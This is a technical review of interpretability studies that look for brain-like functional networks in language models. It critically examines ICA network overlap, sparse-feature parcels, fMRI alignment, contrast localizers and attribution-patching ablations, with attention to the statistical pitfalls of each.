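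Liu and colleagues measured resemblance by intersection over union, the number of units that two networks share divided by the number that appear in either. They counted anything above 0.2 as a match, citing their experience in neuroscience and saying that such networks look reasonably similar. This threshold is fairly low, since two networks of 30 units each would pass it with 11 units in common. It corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.33, well below the scores for the matched brain networks, although those networks are much larger relative to the whole and so overlap more by chance. Cookson and D'Esposito also shuffled the region labels 10,000 times to test which scores were better than chance.

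Adding up their match counts gives the following:

| Model | Most matches for one template in one dataset | Matches in total | Templates without any match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 208 | 2,716 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 73 | 648 | 1 of 10 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-base | 8 | 19 | 5 of 10 |

The GPT-2 result is too strong to come from randomly chosen units. Two random sets of 30 out of GPT-2's 9,216 recorded units would usually share none. But 208 matches from 100 texts is also strange, because at least one text must have produced three or more networks that matched the same template. In the brain, this would be like finding three default mode networks in one scan. The most likely explanation is that many of the networks within a single text share a core of the same units.

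The number of matches falls sharply as the models get larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to recover the templates. If so, the matches should reappear in ChatGLM3 with longer texts and more components. Liu and colleagues extracted up to 512 components from all three models for a later experiment, but they don't report how many matched the templates. Without such a comparison, the small number of matches in ChatGLM3 fits their explanation no better than the simpler one that ChatGLM3 has no stable networks of this kind. The three models also come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

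In a follow-up, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) used ICA to choose which units to remove from models of about 7 billion parameters. They note that a unit's networks can change with the text samples, which suggests that membership is rather unstable. To avoid missing anything important, they divided 3,200 samples into 80 groups of 40 and extracted 128 networks from each layer for each group, or 10,240 networks per layer. This was in a model with 11,008 units in the middle stage of each feedforward block. With nearly as many networks as units, the comparison with the brain's 7 or 17 networks is rather weak.

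### Switching the networks off

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the networks matter to the model's performance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for several tasks and switched off all ten networks, which together contained less than 2% of the recorded units. As a control, they switched off a random 15%.

| Task for GPT-2 | Accuracy when intact | Random 15% off | Ten networks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
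| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The units in these networks matter far more to the model's performance than random units do. Without them, the model was close to guessing on the sentiment task. The damage varied a lot between networks. On AG News, switching off one network of 15 units lowered accuracy to 0.68, while switching off another of the same size made almost no difference.

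In the two larger models, the same treatment mostly lowered accuracy to zero or close to it. Guessing would get about half of the two-choice questions right, so a score of zero means that the model stopped giving usable answers, which makes the result less informative than it seems. The paper includes one example with a random control, for ChatGLM3. With a random 15% of its units turned off, the model still wrote a fluent summary of a news story. With a single network turned off, it mostly produced fragments or strings of numbers, but the summary was still recognisable without the largest network, which had 4,016 of the 114,688 units.

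The AG News figures for GPT-2 also contain the study's best evidence for overlap, though Liu and colleagues don't point it out. The ten networks have between 15 and 72 units each, and the sizes add up to 366. A separate table lists 86 different units in ten AG News networks. If these are the same ten networks, as they appear to be, the average unit belongs to more than four of them.

But such heavy overlap could also arise simply because some units vary much more than others. A unit's weight in a column of *A* is its correlation with the source multiplied by its own standard deviation. A unit with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with some source gets a weight of 0.9, while a unit with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1 gets a weight of 5. With a single cut-off, a few highly variable units can therefore qualify for many networks. Liu and colleagues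 describe centring and whitening the data, but neither step puts the individual units on the same scale. This explanation is a real possibility because transformers are known to have coordinates with enormous activations.

It would also make the random control too weak. A random 15% of units is a larger set than the ten networks, but it may contain few of the loudest units. A fairer control would switch off units that are just as loud and in the same layers but belong to no network. In their follow-up on pruning, Liu and colleagues did rescale every unit to the same variance before running ICA. They also compared their method with FLAP, which scores units by how much their activity fluctuates. After each method had removed 20% of the units in Vicuna-7B, the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 16.4 for the ICA method and 16.7 for FLAP, compared with 11.3 for the full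 model. On a chat version of LLaMA 2, the ICA method did better than FLAP on four of six question sets and worse on the other two. Knowing which units form networks seems to add only a little to knowing how much each unit fluctuates.

### Keeping only the networks

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the networks and switching off everything else. They increased the number of components from 10 to 512 and found that roughly 10% of the recorded units were enough for acceptable performance, though the proportion varied between tasks. GPT-2 reached its full accuracy at identifying duplicate questions with 865 units, about 9% of the total, but needed 2,109, or 23%, for judging grammatical acceptability.

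Performance seems to depend more on the number of units than on the number of networks. When the team went from 256 to 512 components in the grammar task, the number of retained units fell from 2,109 to 1,409, and accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.61. The same happened with duplicate questions and with MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Liu and colleagues don't report how GPT-2 performs with the same number of randomly chosen units, or with none, which we would need to know to show that the networks are special.

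Some of the scores for the larger models are also hard to interpret. On the grammar task, Qwen and ChatGLM3 both scored exactly 0.6913 with 64, 128, 256 and 512 components. A model would get the same score by calling every sentence acceptable. On the question-answering task QNLI, the intact ChatGLM3 scored only 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so matching that score with fewer units doesn't show that those units can do the task. The reading comprehension results are more convincing, since ChatGLM3 scored 0.90 when intact and 0.87 with 14% of its recorded units.

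The "neurons" in this study are the pooled outputs of the feedforward blocks, after the second weight matrix, so every MLP neuron still contributes in a layer with even one retained output. The attention heads also remain active, and the residual stream carries the results of both to later layers. The study therefore does not show that the model runs on a tenth of its neurons.

### Does the overlap belong to the model or to the axes?

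A voxel can belong to two networks even if none of its neurons belongs to both. Half of the neurons might belong to one network and half to the other, and the pooled signal would carry both. Cookson and D'Esposito's regions are even larger than voxels, so their data show that networks share regions but can't show that they share neurons. Gordon and colleagues found finely interwoven chains in individual brains, which illustrates how much structure averaging can hide.

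This problem can also arise in an artificial network. The units in the main study by Liu and colleagues are pooled signals, so two separate groups of MLP neurons could feed the same output, just as two groups of cells can lie in the same voxel. The two networks would then share the unit, which is a single number, but not the neurons that feed it.

There is a deeper problem with the choice of axes. In the two-source example, the mixing matrix was

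$$A=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both units carry both sources with equal strength, so the overlap is total. Now describe the same activity along axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$y_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}=s_1,\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}=s_2$$

The new mixing matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each coordinate now belongs to exactly one network and the networks no longer overlap. The activity and the information in it haven't changed.

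This would be a mathematical curiosity if the model's own axes were special. In the residual stream, they mostly are not. Every part of a transformer reads the running vector *x* through a weight matrix and writes its result back through another. If *R* is a rotation, we can rotate everything that writes to the stream and replace each reading matrix *W* with $WR^\top$. Since

$$(WR^\top)(Rx)=Wx$$

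every later calculation receives the same numbers as before, and the model gives the same answers. (GPT-2's layer normalisation treats one direction differently, which still leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions free to rotate.) The outputs that Liu and colleagues recorded go straight into this stream. Two models with identical behaviour could therefore show heavy overlap and no overlap by their method.

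Part of the result would survive a rotation. If *X* becomes *RX*, then *X* = *AS* becomes *RX* = (*RA*)*S*, so the sources keep their time courses and only the lists of members change. The angle between two columns of *A* also stays the same. Comparing networks by this angle instead of by intersection over union could show that a pattern recurs across texts without relying on the axes.

The axes of the residual stream may not be completely arbitrary in practice, since the rogue coordinates that dominate similarity scores suggest that training favours some of them. The axes are much more clearly non-arbitrary for true MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and rotating the axes before that step would change what the model computes. The units in the pruning study come from this middle stage of the MLP, so overlap between networks there would be a fact about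 the model. However, the study used spatial ICA, which pushes the overlap down towards chance.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Some neurons respond to several different things, such as the identity of an object and the task an animal is performing. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. In the simplest case, the neuron's response is a sum of the two influences, like the units in the example, and a change of axes can separate them. In other cases, the response depends on the combination, so a neuron might fire only when $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. No rotation can remove this kind of mixing. It is useful to the brain because a later neuron that only adds up its inputs could not detect whether the signs match from $s_1$ and $s_2$ alone.

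Superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, produces another kind of overlap that rotation can't remove. Suppose a model uses two units to represent three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Three different directions can't all lie on two axes, however we rotate them, so at least one coordinate must serve several features. This overlap causes little error if the features seldom occur together. When one feature is active with a strength of 1, reading along the direction of another gives −0.5, and a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this error.

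Standard ICA can't recover features in superposition because it never returns more components than there are signals. Researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. For Llama-3.1-8B, one published set of autoencoders has 32,768 directions for each layer's 4,096 coordinates. Each direction is a sparse feature and ideally represents one recognisable thing.

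### Grouping sparse features into parcels

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, build their map of a model from sparse features because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to give them a stable role. The study's main model is Google's Gemma2-2B, with 16,384 sparse features in each of 26 layers. The team also mapped a larger Gemma model and Llama-3.1-8B.

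They fed the models questions and answers from datasets that test 45 different abilities, and averaged each feature's activation over every sentence of the answers. Then they discarded features that were active in fewer than 3% of sentences, along with those that responded too broadly. To measure breadth, they used

$$G=1-\frac{\mathrm{mean}(|x|)^2}{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)}$$

A feature has a *G* of 0 if it is equally active in every sentence, and 0.95 if it is equally active in 5% of sentences and silent in the rest. For Gemma2-2B, the team kept the more selective half of the features. The 3% rule has the opposite effect and may well have removed some of the most specific features.

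They grouped the remaining features into "parcels", named after the regions in a brain atlas. A feature *j* goes to the parcel *p* with the lowest value of

$$J(j,p)=1-\cos(z_j,\mu_p)+\lambda\sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell-\ell_j|$$

The first part is small when the feature's responses $z_j$ resemble the parcel's average $\mu_p$. The sum penalizes features whose layer $\ell_j$ is far from those of the rest of the parcel, where $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. With λ set to 0.01, the penalty is mild, so a parcel can span several layers. The team tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, based partly on a language model's ratings of how clear and distinct the parcel descriptions were. That number is close to the top of the range.

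Every feature belongs to exactly one parcel, so the parcels form a hard partition, like the 2011 brain maps, and cannot share features. Abilities can still overlap, because each of the 45 abilities draws on a weighted set of parcels and one parcel can serve several abilities. Two parcels can also use the same coordinates of the residual stream, because every sparse feature is spread over those coordinates. Whether parcels overlap therefore depends, again, on whether we describe them by features or by coordinates.

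Decent evidence suggests that the parcels are more than arbitrary clusters. The texts that activate a parcel most strongly had an average similarity of 0.64 to each other and 0.43 to the top texts of other parcels. This difference is partly a result of the method, because the team grouped features by the texts that activate them. A better test is whether a short description of a parcel predicts how strongly it responds to new examples. The parcel descriptions predicted this better than descriptions from random clusters, neurons or keywords alone. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

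Sun and colleagues then used the map to study failures. When Gemma2-2B gave false answers to questions designed to invite popular misconceptions, parcels for looking up facts were more active and parcels for checking them were less active. When it gave false answers to plain factual questions, coordination between fact-retrieval parcels was weaker. Detectors built on such differences scored an average of 0.68 for the small Gemma model and 0.84 for the larger one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also adjusted parcel activity to raise the small model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 38% to 99%, which is useful only if the model still answers harmless questions.

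These results show that the parcels are useful groupings, but they don't establish that the model is divided into 270 parts. A different set of sparse features or a different number of parcels would give a different map. The team says that its parcels, unlike those of the cortex, have no location, and that a shared task label does not imply the same computation.

### Matching groups of units to human brain networks

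All of this leaves open whether the networks in a model have anything to do with those in a human brain. A model could have perfectly stable networks of its own that resemble no human ones. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that groups of units in language models mirror specific brain networks. (This is a different Sun, from the same laboratory as Liu and colleagues.)

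The study covers BERT and three generations of Meta's Llama models, and uses the same kind of pooled unit as Liu and colleagues. The team fed the models the transcript of a spoken story and used fMRI scans of 59 people who had listened to it. To match the activations to the scans, they averaged each unit's activations over the words in each scan interval and blurred the result to imitate the slow blood response. They then looked for 64 time courses that could be combined to reconstruct every unit's activity, using only a few for each unit. These time courses captured about 50% of the variance in the Llama models and 60% in BERT.

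Then they used the 64 patterns to reconstruct the signal in every voxel. This produced a map of the brain areas that follow each pattern, and software compared these maps with the 17 standard networks. One pattern in Llama 3, for example, rose when activity in the language network and two salience networks rose, and when activity in the lateral visual cortex fell. Most of the maps involved several networks. The groups of units in the model do not overlap, because the team assigned each unit only to its strongest pattern, although the method allowed units to draw on several.

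A weakness of this method is that the listeners and the models received the same words, so any signal that follows the story can correlate with activity in some part of the brain. The rate of speech alone would do this, as would sentence boundaries. Sun and colleagues tested whether each map was consistent across the 59 listeners, but they all heard the same story, so a coincidence in its timing would affect everyone. The paper describes no comparison with an untrained model or with shuffled patterns, either of which would help show how much of the match comes from what the models have learned. The team acknowledges that one fMRI session is not enough.

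The claim that newer models are organised in a more brain-like way is even weaker. It relies partly on patterns that rise with the lateral visual cortex and fall with the language network. The correlations between these patterns were much more uniform in Llama 3 than in the older models, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.16 to 0.21. But Llama 3 had only three such patterns, so its standard deviation is based on three pairs, compared with ten for BERT's five patterns and fifteen for Llama 2's six.

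The parcels in NeuroCogMap also predict brain activity. On held-out data from ten language-related areas of the cortex, the correlation between predicted and actual signals averaged 0.41 for the parcels, 0.37 for ordinary language-model features and 0.12 for word rate alone. The gain over ordinary features is modest, so most of the predictive power doesn't depend on grouping features into parcels.

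Another recent study uses sparse features without grouping them by shared activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo (2026) sorted the features of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B by type and found that those for meaning alone recovered 94% of the best prediction of brain responses to language. They did much better than other features with the same variance, so variance can't explain the result. Five kinds of meaning also matched different brain regions, roughly as earlier neuroscience had suggested. But Guo chose those five categories in advance, so the study tests whether a model's features match known brain regions, not whether the model's units form networks by themselves.

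## Can task-evoked responses be measured in a model?

Choosing the categories in advance, as Guo did, is normal practice in task-based brain imaging. A localizer, for instance, tests one chosen ability by contrasting a task that requires it with a similar task that doesn't. The same experiment is easy to run on a language model, but showing that the model depends on the most responsive units for that ability is much harder. For abilities other than language, the findings so far conflict.

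### From a scan to a localizer

Suppose a person in a scanner reads sentences for some seconds, then strings of made-up words, then rests, and repeats this cycle many times. Researchers usually analyse such a recording with the general linear model. For each voxel, it is

$$y = X\beta+\varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the voxel's time series. Each column of *X* is the time course we would expect from a voxel that responded to only one condition, and the matching entry of β is how strongly this voxel responds to that condition. Whatever the columns can't explain goes into ε. To make the column for sentences, the researcher writes down a series that is 1 while sentences are on the screen and 0 otherwise, then delays and smooths it to imitate the blood response. Further columns can absorb head movements and the slow drift of the scanner. The values of β that leave the smallest squared error are

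$$\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

A contrast is a comparison between these values. With the weights $c=(1,-1,0,\dots)$, the sum $c^\top\hat\beta$ is the response to sentences minus the response to non-words. Dividing it by its standard error gives a t-value:

$$t=\frac{c^\top\hat\beta}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2\,c^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}c}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unexplained part. A t-value of 5 means that the difference is five times as large as its typical error. (Imaging software also corrects for the similarity between successive images.)

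A localizer applies a contrast like this to one person at a time and keeps the voxels with the highest t-values. The same function is located in slightly different places in different brains, so a group average would blur it.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used three localizers from neuroscience. One compares responses to sentences and non-words to find the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. According to *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), this network responds to both the rules of language and which words tend to occur together. People with damage confined to it have serious trouble with language but can mostly still do arithmetic and reason.

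The second contrast, between hard and easy problems, identifies the multiple-demand network, which supports working memory, attention and cognitive control in many kinds of task. The third identifies a network for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. It compares stories about a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of an old version of the facts, so subtracting the response to the second kind from the response to the first should leave only the response to reasoning about minds.

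### What drops out in a model and what stays

A model has no blood response, so the columns of *X* need no delay or smoothing. If we record one activation per stimulus, the general linear model reduces to a comparison of two averages. The studies of language models use Welch's t-test, which allows the two conditions to have different variances:

$$t=\frac{\bar a_P-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P+s_N^2/n_N}}$$

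The subscript *P* stands for the condition of interest and *N* for the control. The averages are $\bar a$, the variances are $s^2$, and *n* is the number of stimuli. Head movement, fatigue and practice don't affect measurements in a model, and a researcher can present every stimulus in a fresh context, so the order doesn't matter.

A model also has no trial noise, so all the unexplained variance comes from differences between stimuli. The t-value therefore only indicates whether a difference would also appear with other stimuli of the same kind. Presenting each sentence four times averages out some of the noise in a person's responses but provides no new information about a model. A researcher who counted the copies as separate stimuli would nevertheless roughly double the model's t-value.

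The number of different stimuli strongly affects whether a unit's response can be detected. Suppose a unit's activation has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.5 in one condition, and an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3 in the other. Its t-value would be about 3.5 with 240 stimuli in each condition, but about 0.7 with ten. At 0.7, the unit would be hard to distinguish from units that differ by chance.

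The choice of control condition matters as much in a model as in a brain, and a control that works for people may not work for a model. For example, non-words look much like words to a reader, but a tokenizer tends to break them into more pieces. A unit that is equally active in both conditions gets a t-value near zero, even if it is essential to the task.

### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, whereas a person in the scanner typically gets 96. They recorded the output of every layer at the last token, which is the residual stream at that depth. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates thus has 131,072 "units", although each coordinate is counted once per layer and its value carries over from layer to layer. They defined the model's language network as the units with the highest t-values.

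The team then switched off between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters, and compared the drop in scores on three collections of language tests with the drop from switching off equally many random units. Even at 0.125%, or 164 units in the Llama example, the drop was large (an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). With 1% of its units off, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of repeated "fool"s, whereas with random units off it finished the sentence as usual.

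The units also resembled the human language network in how they responded to new material. In people, this network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and to "Jabberwocky" sentences (grammatical, but with made-up content words), and least to scrambled made-up words. The model units showed a similar pattern, and they responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language. The way the units were selected partly explains the difference between sentences and non-words, but it doesn't explain the responses to Jabberwocky, arithmetic and code.

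It is less clear whether these units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that after the ablation, the models could no longer do any task posed in words. People with damage to the language network can work with pictures or numbers to show that they still reason, but a text-only model can receive questions only as text. So the ablation shows that the units are necessary for processing text, but it can't show the separation between language and thought that neurologists see in patients.

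Other researchers have used a similar approach to study finer distinctions within grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) reports that, among 57 languages, those with similar syntax share more of the units involved in matching verbs to their subjects.

### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the other two localizers on ten models. If a model has a multiple-demand network, switching it off should hurt performance more on harder mathematics questions than on easier ones. This happened in three models. Switching off the theory-of-mind units had the expected effect in four models.

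Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested this further with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their theory-of-mind localizer had ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. Their mathematics localizer had 100 sums with numbers between 100 and 200, and 100 with numbers between 1 and 20. They set the top 1% of units to zero and measured the damage with three theory-of-mind tests and three tests of mathematical or visual reasoning. As controls, they did the same with a random 1% of units and with the 1% that had the lowest t-values.

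Ablating the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six tests. On the MATH test, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating either the top or the random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, the mathematics units mattered more than the theory-of-mind units.

Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least activated, but these units have the most negative t-values. A unit with a t-value of −10 responds much more to easy sums than to hard ones and may well be important for arithmetic, which makes the result for the bottom units less puzzling. A control group of uninvolved units would have t-values near zero. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, but the localizer failed there too.

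The cross-over between mathematics and theory of mind might partly reflect the number of stimuli. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of units would exceed a t-value of 2.6 by chance, and the team kept the top 1%. Selecting a fixed share of units always produces a "network", whether or not one exists. A ranking based on 200 sums is much more reliable than one based on 20 stories, so the mathematics set may contain fewer units selected by chance.

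In *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026), Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues addressed both weaknesses. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is understanding what people mean beyond their literal words, as in irony. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new stimuli, 100 per condition, modelled on experiments that had worked in brain scanners. As a control, they used the units with t-values closest to zero. The study covered 20 models and eight versions of the localizer.

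On average, ablating the theory-of-mind units hurt performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than ablating the control units did. In the team's statistical model, theory-of-mind performance was 0.25 lower than in the intact model and 0.06 lower than after the control ablation. For pragmatics, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. If these estimates are on the same scale, as they seem to be, zeroing the control units, which barely responded to the contrast, did about three quarters as much damage as zeroing the theory-of-mind units.

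The evidence for shared social reasoning is also not very specific. Only three of the eight localizers clearly or marginally beat their control, and the damage to pragmatics was not credibly greater than the damage to general language ability. Ablating the units affected entity tracking (following where objects are and what happens to them) about as much as it affected the social tasks. False-belief stories are usually about objects that someone has moved, so the localizer may have found units that track objects. Tsvilodub and colleagues say that both abilities might rely on tracking objects.

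### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report much stronger separation between abilities. They chose units by estimating how much each one affects the answer, rather than by how it responds.

We can measure this directly using two versions of a problem with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". We run the model on one version, replace a single neuron's activation with its value from the other version, and see how far the answer shifts. But Qwen2.5-72B has almost 2.4 million MLP neurons, so testing them all would take that many runs for each pair of sentences.

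Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $\mathcal L$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the alternative, and let $z_i$ be the activation of neuron *i*. If $\mathcal L$ changes roughly in a straight line as $z_i$ changes, then

$$\mathcal L(z_i^{\text{orig}})-\mathcal L(z_i^{\text{alt}})\;\approx\;\big(z_i^{\text{orig}}-z_i^{\text{alt}}\big)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_i}$$

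The right-hand side is the neuron's attribution. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the derivatives for all neurons at once. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the lead of "are" over "is". Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron whose activation differs far more between the two sentences but doesn't affect the verb gets zero. The estimate fails when the straight line is a bad approximation, for example if a later step in the calculation is saturated. Han and colleagues therefore also tested the selected neurons by ablation.

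They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, and most had about 1,000 pairs of problems. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attributions, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then measured how much the neurons for every two tasks overlapped, using intersection over union as Liu and colleagues did for their networks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

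Two tasks from the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains share about 6%. Two random sets of this size would share only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than chance would produce. The contrast weakens when the sets get larger. When the team kept 5% of neurons for each task, the averages were 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains. The separation is therefore a property of a small number of highly influential neurons, and most of the network may be much less divided.

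For the ablation, Han and colleagues chose neurons using one task and tested them on another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value from the alternative version of the problem.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
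| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The overall averages were 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 combinations, some of which pair nearly identical tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Weighting each domain equally would lower that average to about 19 points. The difference in the ablation test was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

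As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2. It could do the language tasks but got only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs right, when guessing would give 25%, because it mostly chose the same answer for both versions. Overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them (compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models), mostly because of the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio was 1.6, at the edge of significance.

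This is decent evidence that the tasks alone don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in size as well as ability. The same 0.1% cut-off would have selected just 37 neurons per task, too few for a precise estimate of overlap. An untrained network as large as the main models would be a useful second control.

Similar wording could also explain the overlap, since problems about physics mention objects and problems about social life mention people. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and recovered the four domains much less well than with the neurons. The best text measure scored 0.39 and the neurons 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In a regression that controlled for this text measure, belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap, but its coefficient was 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when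 they controlled for the three cruder measures. So the meaning of the prompts probably explains a good part of the overlap.

These comparisons used only the prompts, but the answers could also affect which neurons two tasks share. The team measured attribution at the last token before the answer, where many influential neurons may only raise the probability of particular words. The arithmetic problems all have numbers as answers, and the emotion tasks have words for feelings. Two tasks could therefore share neurons because they have the same kind of answer, even if they share no reasoning. Using the same answers in every domain, such as "yes" and "no", would help to separate the effect of shared answers from that of shared reasoning.

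### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in almost every step between choosing the stimuli and scoring the answers.

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Residual-stream coordinate | Residual-stream coordinate | Residual-stream coordinate | MLP neuron |
| Chosen by | Response | Response | Response | Estimated effect on the answer |
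| Stimuli | 240 per condition for language, 10 for theory of mind | 10 per condition for theory of mind, 100 for mathematics | 100 per condition | Mostly about 1,000 matched pairs per task |
| Control | Random units | Random and lowest-t units | Units with t near zero | Neurons from other domains |
| Scoring | Likelihood of each answer | Letter that the model writes | Likelihood of each answer | Likelihood of each answer |

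The most important difference is probably that units are selected by their responses. A unit can respond strongly to false-belief stories because the stories contain more names of people, even if nothing later in the model uses that response to answer questions about beliefs. Attribution patching gives such a unit a low score. Selecting units by response may be less of a problem for language, because sentences and non-words differ so much, and in ways so relevant to predicting text, that many of the responding units are likely to matter.

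However, attribution patching and the localizer both start from a difference between two versions, so both miss a unit that does the same essential work in each. Han and colleagues' pairs are closely matched, often differing in one word or number, so most of the work of reading the problem cancels out. This could explain why ablating their language neurons lowered scores on other tasks by less than half a point, while AlKhamissi and colleagues' ablation left models unable to use text at all. Neurons that select between "is" and "are" are a much narrower group than units that distinguish language from gibberish. Because of this cancellation, the four domains may also share a lot of machinery that isn't reflected in the 3.0%.

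The choice of unit to record also matters. The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so a 1% sample of its coordinates can mix many functions, and zeroing one coordinate disturbs everything the model stores along that axis. An MLP neuron is a more plausible candidate for a specialised part.

The studies also disabled their units differently. Han and colleagues gave the neurons values from the wrong answer, which pushes the model toward that answer. When they instead set the neurons to zero in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the drop in score within the domain shrank from 32.9 to 6.2 points for formal reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.5 for social reasoning. Zeroing the social neurons still lowered scores on social tasks by about one point more than on other tasks. On one of Jamaa and colleagues' tests, which has 231 questions, one point is about two questions. An effect that small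 would be very hard to detect there, so their negative result and Han and colleagues' positive one are closer than they first appear.

The scoring method may widen the gap further. In Jamaa and colleagues' tests, the model had to write the letter of the correct answer to get a point. A damaged model might still favour the right answer but no longer follow the format, and this could happen whichever units the researcher removed. Comparing the likelihoods that the model assigns to the possible answers avoids this problem, but it can give credit to a model that can no longer write a usable reply.

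Finding out which of these differences matters most would be fairly easy. A researcher could take one model and one set of theory-of-mind questions, choose one group of units by response and another by attribution from the same stimuli, and apply every kind of ablation to both groups.

### Circular selection

Circular selection means choosing units and measuring their responses with the same data. Suppose that none of the 131,072 units in the Llama example responds differently to sentences and non-words. With 240 stimuli in each condition, the 1% of units with the highest t-values will still average about 2.7, because of which stimuli happened to be in the experiment. The average for those same units would drop to about zero with new stimuli. Recording activations exactly doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from the choice of stimuli.

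The remedy is to choose units with one set of stimuli and measure them with another. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this when measuring the response pattern of their language units. In each of ten rounds, Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units with 90% of their stimuli and tested them on the remaining 10%. The difference was significant again in at least eight rounds for most of their localizers, and in five to seven for the strictest ones, which require a unit to pass several comparisons at once.

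But held-out stimuli can share an incidental feature with the other stimuli if they all come from the same template or writer. If GPT-5 tends to use longer sentences in belief stories than in control stories, it will probably do so in the held-out 10% too. A stricter test is to try the units on questions from entirely different sources, as both Jamaa and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues did with their ablations.

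### Reverse inference

A localizer shows that units respond when a task calls for theory of mind. Researchers are often tempted to turn this around and conclude that a model is using theory of mind whenever those units are active. Neuroscientists call this step reverse inference. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist, analysed it in 2006 with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{process}\mid\text{activity})=\frac{P(\text{activity}\mid\text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{activity})}$$

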